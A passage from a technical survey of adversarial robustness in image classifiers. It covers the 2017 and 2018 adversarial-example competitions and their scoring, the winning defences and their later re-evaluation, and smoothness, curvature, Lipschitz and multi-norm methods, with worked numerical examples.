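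Rony and Hafemann found that adversarially trained substitutes gave better attack directions than ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues found similar results on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network kept 84.39 per cent accuracy against examples made on an ordinary network, but only 66.00 per cent against examples made on a TRADES network.

Teams submitted models and attacks in parallel between July and November 2018. The organisers tested each new model against the five leading attacks and each new attack against the five leading models. They updated the leading five in two development rounds and ran the final scoring on 500 new images. A defence could therefore face attacks that did not exist when its developers built it. But the developers received scores against the leading attacks during the contest, so they could tune a model against earlier versions of the final attacks.

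Testing 100 models against 100 attacks on 200 images, with 1,000 queries per image, would have taken up to 925 days on one graphics processor. The organisers instead tested every pair on ten images, dropped the weaker half of the entries, and repeated this with more images until ten models and ten attacks remained. This reduced the maximum to 82 days, but a good entry could in principle have been eliminated after only ten images.

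### How the scoring worked

For each image s, the organisers took the smallest change that any of the five best untargeted attacks had found. A model's score was the median of these distances:

d(s) = min ‖sₐ − s‖₂, over the five attacks a

score = median of d(s), over all images s

Here sₐ is the adversarial image that attack a produced, and a higher score is better. If an attack failed, the organisers substituted a uniform grey image, which usually gives a large distance. An image that the model already misclassified had a distance of zero, according to the track's official page, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018).

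The table works through three invented images. The fifth attack fails on the lighthouse, and the model mislabels the dog before any attack.

| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Attack 5 | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Lighthouse | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 20 (grey image) | 2.2 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model scores 0.9, the median of 0, 0.9 and 2.2. With many images, the score is roughly the L2 radius at which the model's union accuracy under the five attacks falls to 50 per cent.

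Clean accuracy also affects the score, because each misclassified clean image counts as a distance of zero. If a model makes no mistakes on 100 clean images, its score is about the 50th smallest of 100 positive distances. If it gets 30 wrong, its score is about the 20th smallest of the remaining 70. Raising the TRADES robustness weight too far could therefore add enough zeros to lower the score, even though the other distances grow.

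### The three winning defences

The TRADES team, which competed as Petuum-CMU, took first place in the defence track. It trained a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152 separately, then added their logits with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. On their code page, Zhang, Yu and colleagues say that the entry ranked first among 1,995 submissions and beat the runner-up by 11.41 per cent. The track had only 352 participants, who could each submit up to five times a day.

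The 11.41 per cent lead is in the mean L2 distance, but the organisers defined the score as a median. In the example, if the smallest change for the lighthouse rose from 2.2 to 8.2, the mean would rise from 1.03 to 3.03 but the median would stay at 0.9. A few images that are very hard to attack can therefore widen a lead in the mean without changing the median, so the team's lead in the official score may have been larger or smaller than 11.41 per cent.

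A team from Tsinghua University, competing as Wilson, came second. It trained on PGD examples made on the model itself and examples made on three other networks. When making examples on the other networks, the team stopped the attack as soon as an adversarially trained model made a mistake, which adjusted the attack's strength to each image. Examples made without this early stop did not help. The team also tried a penalty that resembles the second term of TRADES. It trained several models together and penalised the divergence between one model's output on an attacked image and the other models' average output on the clean image. This improved results on Tiny ImageNet only marginally. The final entry was an ensemble of two ResNet-18 networks and an Inception-V4.

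Rony and Hafemann came third with a single network, a ResNeXt-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They used ordinary adversarial training with a different attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN). Unlike PGD, DDN looks for the image closest to the original that the model misclassifies. If the change to the original exceeded a set maximum, they reduced it to that maximum. The maximum was 2.0 according to the chapter, but the example command published with their code, *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge*, sets it to 1.

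All three teams used adversarial training and two used ensembles, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of the TRADES loss. The networks also differed in size, and the TRADES team expanded its training set to 550,000 images through data augmentation. Measuring the effect of the loss alone would require training the same networks on the same data with each loss.

The entries may also have differed in the norm used in training. Rony and Hafemann trained on L2 changes, which the contest also used for scoring. The TRADES team's description doesn't specify the norm, but the training attack it describes uses the sign of the gradient, as PGD usually does under an L∞ limit. If the team trained on L∞ changes, its win is some evidence that robustness can carry over from one Lp norm to another.

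Two of the three teams also won an attack track. Petuum-CMU won the targeted track and came third in the untargeted track, which Rony and Hafemann won. Each team's own attack was therefore among the five that determined its defence score. This probably didn't help either team, because an attack built on models similar to a team's defence should, if anything, transfer better to it.

### The white-box test after the contest

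Brendel and colleagues later attacked the three winning defences with four gradient-based white-box methods, which had full access to the models. They compared the defences with an ordinary ResNet-18 and with a ResNet-50 trained by adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between the logits for clean and attacked images. The winners had been far more robust than these baselines against label-only attacks, but this improvement seemed to carry over to the white-box attacks only "to a small extent".

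The winning defences made small adversarial changes harder to find in 1,000 queries, but such changes often still existed, so much of the measured gain depended on the attacker's limited access. The contest did improve label-only attacks. With the same number of queries, the winning ones came much closer to the strength of gradient-based attacks than the baseline attacks had.

### New attack methods, but one measure of distance

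The challenge was a good test of defences against new attack methods because the attackers were independent of most of the defenders, could adapt to each model by querying it, and kept improving their methods. The second-placed targeted attack, described in *Guessing Smart* (2018), used smooth, low-frequency noise because winning defences in the previous year's contest had filtered out fine detail. *Guessing Smart* treats the contest's top five models as representative of the best defences of the time, since more than 60 teams had competed.

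The challenge was a poor test of robustness to new threat models because L2 distance determined every score. The rules allowed attackers to bend shapes or shift colours, but the scoring rewarded them for keeping the L2 distance small. A Tiny ImageNet image has 12,288 pixel values, so a colour shift that changes each by 0.05 on a 0 to 1 scale has an L2 length of about 5.5, even if a person barely notices it. A high score therefore does not show that a model would withstand StAdv or ReColor.

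Two other contests had different rules for what attackers could see and change. One was held at the 2017 conference, then called NIPS. The other was the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge, which Google researchers announced in September 2018.

| | 2017 contest | 2018 challenge | Unrestricted contest, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access to the model | None | Labels from 1,000 queries per image | Code and weights |
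| Allowed changes | L∞ limit of 4 to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale | Any, scored by L2 length | Any image that human judges label unanimously |
| Measure of a defence | Average accuracy over all attacks | Median of the smallest changes | No confident mistake for 90 days |

### The 2017 contest: a high average and a weak worst case

In the 2017 contest, each attack had to produce altered images without access to the defences it would face. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues then ran every defence on the images from every attack, as they describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). Brendel and colleagues considered such attacks much easier to defend against than attacks on a particular model.

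The winning team, TSAIL, trained a second network to estimate the adversarial noise in an image and subtract it. The training loss penalised differences between the classifier's internal features for the cleaned image and those for the original photograph. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the team trained on 14 kinds of attack, all with an L∞ limit of 16, and averaged the logits of four classifiers.

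Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defence's accuracy under the single attack that lowered it most. The table gives percentages for some entries.

| Rank | Entry | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1 | 6.8 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| 56 | Best baseline | 77.3 | 1.9 |

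The winner failed on most images under at least one attack, while the entry in 24th place had the best worst-case accuracy. This did not show in the average, which weighted weak and strong attacks equally. The average also included targeted attacks, the best of which succeeded only 40 per cent of the time. The best baseline came from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which trains a model partly on adversarial examples made on other networks. This baseline classified 97.9 per cent of clean images correctly but only 1.9 per cent under its worst attack.

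Even worst-case accuracy can be higher than union accuracy, because different attacks can succeed on different images. If one attack fools a model on half the images and a second fools it on the other half, worst-case accuracy is 50 per cent and union accuracy is zero. The 2018 challenge was stricter than worst-case accuracy because it took the most successful attack on each image separately. Another 2018 contest, the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses, used an "all-or-nothing" rule. Its winning defence, described in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), reached 50.6 per cent accuracy against 48 unknown attackers.

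### The unrestricted challenge

The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge dropped the Lp limit. Brown and Olsson (2018) explained in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that real attackers often don't need to keep their changes small. A model had to tell birds from bicycles, and an attacker could submit any picture of either, including a new photograph, a 3D rendering or an image from a generative model.

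Attackers were not limited to small changes to labelled photographs, so the organisers could not assume that the original label still applied and needed human judges to supply it. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that an attack should succeed only if every judge gave the image one label and the model confidently gave it the other. The model could abstain, but it had to label at least 80 per cent of a private set of clean images correctly, so that it could not abstain on everything.

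A single confident mistake would break a defence. The organisers planned to publish successful and unsuccessful attack images every week, and new defences had to withstand all the earlier images. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money. Later red-teaming contests for language models also let attackers write inputs without a distance limit.

Before the full contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, one using L∞ changes, one using L2 changes, and one using shifts and rotations. The project page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists the results as percentages of correct answers, with each model allowed to abstain on a fifth of the images.

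| Model | L∞ attack | L2 attack | Shifts and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet, trained on ImageNet | 1.6 | 4.0 | 92.2 |
| TRADESv2 (January 2019) | 100 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (December 2019) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Unlike the Adversarial Vision Challenge, the warm-up covered several threat models, and an entry based on TRADES did well on all of them. But the organisers had announced the attacks in advance, so developers could prepare for each one. Brown and colleagues expected many entries to fit these attacks and fail on others, so they planned to follow the warm-up with an open contest.

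Results were less favourable on a simpler version of the task, with two handwritten digits. A baseline network with PGD adversarial training scored 19.6 per cent on the L∞ attack and zero on the other two.

The full contest appears never to have opened. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were checking the perfect score and preparing to launch, according to the copy of the project page at Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, updated in December 2025, dates the last code change to 17 September 2020. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a contest that another group did run without the small-change limit. It invited attackers to make large, visible changes to ImageNet photographs as long as people could still recognise the subject.

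## Smoothness penalties on gradients, curvature and logits

Smoothness penalties limit how quickly a model's loss or outputs change around each training image. All three winning teams in the Adversarial Vision Challenge trained their networks on attacked images, but many smoothness penalties need no simulated attack, so they might also work against attacks the developer did not expect. Some of these penalties improved robustness, while others only made adversarial examples harder for gradient methods to find.

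### Why the choice of norm favours one threat model

For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · ∇ℓ(x)

where ∇ℓ(x), the input gradient, lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel value. If the attacker can choose any δ with an Lp norm of at most ε, the worst loss is about

ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Lq is the dual norm of Lp. L1 and L∞ are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual.

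Suppose an image has two pixels, the gradient of the loss with respect to them is (0.3, −0.4), and ε is 0.1. An L∞ attacker raises the first pixel by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, which increases the loss by 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. An L2 attacker moves a distance of 0.1 along the gradient, which increases the loss by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. An L1 attacker changes only the second pixel, lowering it by 0.1, which increases the loss by 0.04.

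Now suppose another model has the gradient (0.5, 0) at the same image. Both gradients have an L2 norm of 0.5, so an L2 penalty is the same for both models. But an L∞ attacker gains only 0.05 against the new model, compared with 0.07 against the old one. A developer who penalises the L1 norm is therefore preparing for L∞ attacks, even without generating any. The two norms can differ widely on real images, because the L1 norm of a gradient with n entries can be up to √n times its L2 norm, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image.

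The approximation also gets worse as the change gets larger. StAdv can turn a pixel beside a sharp edge from black to white, and the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the effect of such a large change.

### Input-gradient and Jacobian penalties

The simplest method penalises the input gradient directly:

minimise over θ: E [ ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖² ]

Training with a gradient penalty takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training, because it must calculate the gradient and then differentiate through that calculation. Adversarial training multiplies the computation by about the number of attack steps.

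A model can reduce this penalty by scaling up its logits, which leaves its predicted classes unchanged. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 and its input gradient has a length of 0.2. Multiplying the logits by 3 raises the probability to 0.9986 and shrinks the gradient to about 0.008, but the input is no further from the decision boundary.

A Jacobian penalty avoids this problem. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel, and the penalty is λ times the sum of their squares. Multiplying the logits by 3 makes this penalty nine times larger. Scaling the logits down would shrink the penalty without moving the decision boundary, but it would also make the model less confident in correct answers, which raises the cross-entropy loss on those images. Computing the exact Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, ten for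 CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, so developers usually estimate the penalty from random combinations of logits.

The TRADES paper, which proposes a competing method, reimplemented two early smoothness penalties on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at an L∞ radius of 0.031. Robust accuracy was 0 per cent with an input-gradient penalty and 0.15 per cent with stability training, which adds Gaussian noise to an image and penalises the resulting change in output. TRADES reached 56.61 per cent. The two penalised networks had clean accuracies of 95.34 and 94.64 per cent respectively, about the same as with ordinary training, so the penalties may have been too weak to change the models much. The results show that such penalties can fail completely, but not that they fail at every setting.

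### Curvature regularisation

Even if the gradient is small at the original image, it can grow quickly nearby. The curvature of the loss measures how fast the gradient changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training sharply reduces this curvature. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples and attacked it at an L∞ radius of 4/255. Fine-tuning raised the network's accuracy from 38.0 to 61.0 per cent under a one-step attack, and from 0.2 to 56.9 per cent under 20-step PGD. When the loss is nearly linear, a single gradient already gives the attacker a good direction, so extra steps add little.

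They also derived a link between curvature and robustness for two classes, assuming that a quadratic function describes the loss near x. Let g be the input gradient, ν the largest curvature in any direction, and c the rise in loss needed to cause an error. The smallest successful L2 change then has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

If ‖g‖ and c are both 1, this distance is close to 1 when the curvature is near zero. It falls to (√9 − 1)/4 = 0.5 with a curvature of 4, and to 0.33 with a curvature of 12.

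A more linear loss helps, even though Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving too linearly. A linear model is vulnerable only to the extent that its gradient is large. Curvature lets the loss rise faster than the gradient at the original image would suggest.

CURE, the method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed, penalises the change in the gradient over a short distance h:

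ℓ(x) + γ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here z is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1. Ideally the penalty would cover every direction, but each one requires another backward pass, so they used a single direction based on the gradient, along which curvature tends to be high. They took the gradient's sign because they planned to test against L∞ attacks, although the gradient itself gave almost identical results. The penalty needs two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong training attack, and they applied it for only 20 epochs to a network already trained in the ordinary way.

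On CIFAR-10, a wide network trained with CURE reached 41.4 per cent accuracy under 20-step PGD at a radius of 8/255, compared with 45.8 per cent for adversarial training. On a ResNet-18, the figures were 36.3 and 43.7 per cent. To check for gradient masking, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues increased the attack to 100 steps, but the wide network's accuracy fell only to 41.1 per cent. They also measured 44.5 per cent accuracy under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone. Croce and Hein later reported that AutoAttack lowered the wide network's accuracy to 38.50 per cent, so most of the gain from CURE was real.

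### Local linearity regularisation

CURE compares gradients at two points. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) searches the whole allowed set for the point where the linear approximation is worst. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, defined the largest error as

γ(ε, x) = max | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x) |, over all δ in the allowed set

An attack can change the loss by at most this error plus the change that the gradient predicts. For instance, if the clean loss is 0.2, the gradient predicts a rise of at most 0.3 and the error is at most 0.1, then no allowed change can raise the loss above 0.6. LLR therefore penalises both parts:

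ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ | δ* · ∇ℓ(x) |

where δ* is the change at which the linear approximation is worst. In practice gradient steps only approximate δ*, so the trained network has no guarantee.

Qin and colleagues arrived at this penalty by studying weak training attacks. They found that γ was around 10 in CIFAR-10 networks trained with one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 in those trained with four or more. A network trained against a weak attack can therefore learn a highly curved loss surface that protects it only against that attack. Penalising the curvature directly let them use far fewer search steps, and they trained an ImageNet network five times faster than with adversarial training.

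The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, as percentages, for four methods with the same wide network and a radius of 8/255. The strongest attack tried to raise each wrong logit in turn above the correct one.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Weak attack | Strong attack | Very strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27 | 57.94 | 55.26 | 49.79 |
| CURE | 84.45 | 49.41 | 47.69 | 45.51 |
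| TRADES | 88.11 | 53.03 | 51.65 | 50.53 |
| LLR | 86.28 | 56.44 | 54.95 | 52.81 |

LLR does worse than adversarial training under the weak attack but better under the very strong one. LLR later scored 52.84 per cent under AutoAttack, almost exactly the original figure. The original test used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which took far more computation than AutoAttack. On ImageNet, LLR reached 47 per cent at a radius of 4/255, measured on 1,000 images.

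Local linearity is still a concern in recent work on training with one-step attacks, where robustness to PGD can suddenly collapse to nearly zero. Teymourian and colleagues found that a network that has collapsed in this way can resist one-step attacks of some sizes but not others. One network had high accuracy against a step of 6/255 but much lower accuracy at 2/255, so it had overfitted to attacks of a particular size.

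They measure the problem with the cosine of the angle between the input gradients before and after the attack step. If the gradient turns from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8, and CURE's penalty for the same change would be 0.4. If the gradient only doubles in length, the cosine stays at 1, as if nothing had changed, while CURE's penalty would be 1. However, computing the cosine adds almost no work because training already computes both gradients. In one run it began to drop at about batch 3,775, some 50 batches before accuracy under one-step attacks visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. Their method takes shorter attack steps when the loss is more curved, rather than adding a penalty.

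### Flatness in the weights

The penalties so far limit how the loss changes with the input, while weight-flatness methods limit how it changes with the model's weights. Weight-flatness methods mainly address robust overfitting.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) searches for the small change ξ to the weights that most increases the robust training loss R, and minimises the loss at that point:

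minimise over θ: max R(θ + ξ), over all ξ within a set size

This search takes at least one extra gradient step. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, proposed a cheaper method. It comes from a bound on the average test loss of models whose weights vary randomly around the trained ones. With a variance of σ² for each weight, their training objective is approximately

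R(θ) + a‖θ‖² + (σ²/2) · Tr(H)

where a is a constant and Tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the weights. If a model has two weights with curvatures of 10 and 2, and σ² is 0.01, random variation raises the average loss by about 0.005 × 12 = 0.06.

The full trace takes too much computation for a large network, so Wang and colleagues restrict it to the last layer. For adversarial training, the trace for one attacked image is the squared length of the features entering that layer, multiplied by the sum of p(1 − p) over all class probabilities p. In a small test network, penalising only the last layer flattened the whole network almost as well as penalising every layer. The penalty slowed training only slightly, from 5.5 to 5.2 images per second on each chip, compared with 3.7 for AWP.

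On ImageNet, with a large vision transformer and an L∞ radius of 4/255, the penalty raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training from 44.1 to 48.8 per cent, compared with 44.0 per cent for AWP, and barely changed clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 60.8 to 61.7 per cent and AWP to 62.4 per cent, but Wang and colleagues consider differences of less than about one point insignificant. They used two gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack and left out the black-box Square Attack, so their test was less able to detect gradient masking.

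They also report a gain for L2 attacks on ImageNet, from 43.5 to 47.0 per cent. But clean accuracy differs between the L∞ and L2 results, which suggests they trained a separate network for each norm. If so, the L2 gain is not evidence that robustness carried over from L∞. Flatness in the weights may help robustness carry over to new images, which is a different problem from robustness to new attacks.

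### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing was the best-known penalty to fail under stronger attacks. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, noted that adversarial training gives a clean image and its attacked copy the same label, but does not tell the model that they are versions of the same image. They therefore added a penalty on the distance between the two sets of logits:

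J + λ · average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

J is the average loss on a mixture of clean and attacked images, f(x) is the vector of logits, and x′ is an adversarial example that the attacker makes using the label. TRADES has a similar stability term, but it compares probabilities and its attacker maximises that term directly.

The method seemed to be a breakthrough on ImageNet, where earlier defences had almost no robustness to strong white-box attacks. At an L∞ radius of 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 3.9 per cent for their own adversarial training and 1.5 per cent for the best earlier result. The attacks were targeted and used at most ten steps. Adversarial training at this scale took 53 machines about six days.

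Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested an ImageNet model that the developers had released. Starting with the developers' test code, they found that accuracy fell significantly when they increased the attack from 20 steps to 100. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy was 0.6 per cent, and the attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong label for 98.6 per cent of images. Under an untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1 per cent.

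Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing sometimes made the surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the original image. An attacker needed more steps to cross this region but still succeeded. They also noted that the method departs from the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, since part of its loss uses clean images and its training attacks are targeted. Robustness to targeted attacks is easier to achieve, because an untargeted attacker can use any wrong label.

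The developers acknowledged the result but said that the figures in their paper came from other models, which they had not released. The re-evaluation therefore shows that the released model is not robust, but it does not necessarily disprove the 27.9 per cent figure. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also objected that Engstrom and colleagues had tested one model, trained on clean images with the pairing penalty, while Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining the penalty with adversarial training.

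Mosbach and colleagues tested that combination on three datasets, along with two methods from the original paper that take less computation and need no attacked images. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two random clean images, which usually show different things. Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits. Both had appeared to work well on MNIST. The table gives MNIST accuracy in per cent at a radius of 0.3, first under the usual PGD settings and then under a much longer search.

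| Training method | 40 steps, one start | 200 larger steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 |
| Half clean, half attacked images | 95.6 | 88.2 |
| Half clean, half attacked images, with adversarial pairing | 97.2 | 89.9 |
| Attacked images only | 95.2 | 88.0 |
| Attacked images only, with adversarial pairing | 96.6 | 85.7 |

The two low-compute methods had almost no real robustness. Their loss surfaces had many local peaks where PGD got stuck, so the attack needed a lucky starting point to succeed. SPSA with one start also overestimated robustness, measuring 54.1 per cent for logit squeezing. An attack that computes no gradients can still get stuck on a bumpy surface, so CURE's good result under SPSA was weaker evidence than the later AutoAttack figure.

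Adversarial pairing added little to adversarial training. In the last two rows of the table, it raises accuracy under the usual PGD settings but lowers it under the stronger search. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised the accuracy under attack of a network trained only on attacked images from 16.3 to 16.5 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 41.2 to 37.0 per cent. When training mixed clean and attacked images, accuracy under attack rose more, from 9.4 to 13.5 per cent, but Mosbach and colleagues could not rule out that such gains also came from a distorted loss surface.

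### Later penalties under stronger attacks

The same problem recurred in later defences. *LAFEAT*, by Yu, Gao and Xu, describes an attack that uses the network's internal layers. The attacker trains a small classifier on one layer's features, leaving the defended network unchanged, then runs a version of PGD that follows a weighted mixture of the gradients from this classifier and the network's final output. If the gradient from the final output is of little use to the attacker, the gradient from the internal features may still help.

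Manifold regularisation and the prototype conformity loss, two of the defences that Yu and colleagues attacked, use penalties meant to make the model respond smoothly to changes in the image. The table compares them with three methods described above. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 8/255.

| Defence | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under LAFEAT |
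|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold regularisation | 77.68 | 1.35 | 0.21 |
| Prototype conformity loss | 32.32 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| CURE | 41.4 | 38.50 | Not in the comparison |
| LLR | 52.81 | 52.84 | Not in the comparison |
| AWP, with extra unlabelled data | 60.04 | 60.04 | 59.94 |

AutoAttack had already broken the first two defences, so LAFEAT mostly confirmed their failure. But under 100 steps of ordinary PGD, manifold regularisation had a robust accuracy of 77.68 per cent, the same as the reported figure, so a developer relying on that test would have seen nothing wrong.

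The results for CURE, LLR and AWP show that smoothness penalties can work without gradient masking. AWP's figure also reflects adversarial training and extra data, so it cannot be attributed to the penalty alone. Every figure in the table is for L∞ changes of one size, so none shows whether a defence would withstand StAdv or ReColor.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constraint can give a guarantee that does not depend on the strength of the test attack. A network is K-Lipschitz in the L2 norm if moving the input by a distance d never moves the vector of logits by more than Kd. The gap between two logits can then shrink by at most √2 · Kd. If the correct logit leads every other logit by a margin m, no L2 change shorter than

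m / (√2 · K)

can cause an error. With a margin of 1 and K at 1, the guaranteed radius is about 0.71.

Developers can control K through the spectral norm of each layer, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch an input. Estimating this norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose takes little compute. For a plain chain of layers with common activation functions such as ReLU, which never stretch distances, the product of the layers' norms is an upper bound on K. Training can penalise the norms or rescale each layer to keep its norm at 1.

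The product can be far higher than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound is 4, but together the layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The guaranteed radius would be a quarter of the best possible one. Limiting every layer tightly can also reduce the margins, which lowers the radius.

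*Compositional Curvature Bounds* combines this approach with curvature. If ν limits the curvature everywhere, and is not just an estimate at one image, the lower bound on distance from CURE becomes a guarantee. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a training loss that rewards a large guaranteed radius r on correctly classified images:

cross-entropy + λ · exp(−r)

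The penalty is 0.61 for a radius of 0.5 and 0.14 for a radius of 2. An alternative that takes less computation is to penalise the curvature bound for the whole network. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, this bound is the sum of the layers' curvature bounds.

Kannan and colleagues noted in 2018 that certified defences guaranteed much less robustness than adversarial training appeared to provide, and Mosbach and colleagues added that these defences did not yet scale to ImageNet.

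Within its radius, though, a guarantee covers every attack, including those nobody has invented yet and those outside the Lp family, as long as the change to the image has a small enough L2 length. The tenth-of-a-pixel shift of a sharp edge described earlier has an L2 length of 0.98, so a guaranteed radius of 1 would cover it but a radius of 0.5 would not. A colour shift that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 has a length of about 2.8, which neither radius would cover.

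## ImageNet-UA and the transfer of robustness between attack types

Developers tested most of the defences described so far against one kind of Lp perturbation, often at a single size. In 2019, researchers began to measure more systematically how well models trained against one kind of attack resist other kinds. They found that robustness transfers between some attack types but not others, and that stronger training against one attack can make a model weaker against the rest.

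### Training on one attack and testing on five

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, used adversarial training on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with full-size photographs. They studied five types of attack. Three limit the L∞, L2 or L1 norm of the change to the image. The fourth, the elastic attack, is a variant of StAdv that moves neighbouring pixels together smoothly. The fifth, the JPEG attack, converts the image into the frequency coefficients used in JPEG compression and limits the largest change to any coefficient.

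Each attack type had six or seven sizes, each double the last, for a total of 32 attacks. Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks against each type at a range of sizes, then tested every network against all 32 attacks. Every attack targeted a wrong class chosen at random for each image.

The sizes of different attacks have no common scale. An L∞ size of 4 limits each pixel's change to four steps of brightness on the 0 to 255 scale, while an elastic size of 4 limits how far pixels can move before smoothing. If a tester compares a weak version of one attack with a strong version of another, a model can seem robust to the first only because that attack is weak. Kang and colleagues therefore tested each attack over a range of sizes, from one that barely lowered the accuracy of a model trained against it to one that substantially lowered accuracy even after such training, or that changed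 the image enough to confuse people. When they deliberately cut the ranges unevenly, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results.

Training against elastic attacks of size 4 or more generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of those sizes but lowered it against all the other attack types. This result does not depend on how the sizes are matched, because each comparison is between networks facing the same attack at the same size. A tester who used only one elastic size could have missed it. Kang and colleagues were not confident that their elastic attack always found the worst deformation, even with 100 steps, so the networks' true elastic robustness may be lower than measured.

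Training on L2 attacks transferred better than training on L∞ attacks. The L2-trained networks were slightly less accurate against L∞ attacks but more accurate against every other type. This held at every size where L∞ training was useful.

### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

An experiment like this cannot show whether the conflict comes from the training method or from the data. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that for some data no classifier can do well against two kinds of attack at once, however it is trained.

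Their data have two classes, with the label y equally likely to be +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

x₁, …, x_d are independent and normal, with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d

Here p₀ is at least a half and α is a positive constant. Suppose α is 2 and there are 400 weak features, so η is 0.1. Each weak feature alone gives almost no information about the label, but their sum has a mean of 40 or −40, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 20, so its sign matches the label 97.7 per cent of the time.

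An L∞ attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1. The mean of their sum then falls from 40 to −40, so the sum usually has the wrong sign. The same attacker can only lower the strong feature, x₀, from 1 to 0.8, so a classifier that uses x₀ alone is safe. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can change x₀ from 1 to −1 but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier therefore needs the strong feature to resist L∞ changes and the weak ones to resist L1 changes.

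The proof shows that no combination of features avoids this problem. Suppose the label is +1 and the L∞ attacker flips the weak features. The strong feature then points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. The same happens if the label is −1 and the L1 attacker flips the strong feature. The two cases produce inputs with the same distribution, so the classifier cannot distinguish them. If it predicts +1 on 70 per cent of such inputs, it is right 70 per cent of the time in the first case and 30 per cent in the second. The same argument applies with the labels reversed, so the accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100 per cent, a total that a classifier always predicting +1 also reaches.

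For spatial attacks, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid and draw x₀ from a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1/α. They model a small rotation or shift as swapping x₀ with a feature in one of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. Rearranging the weak features has no effect, because they all have the same distribution.

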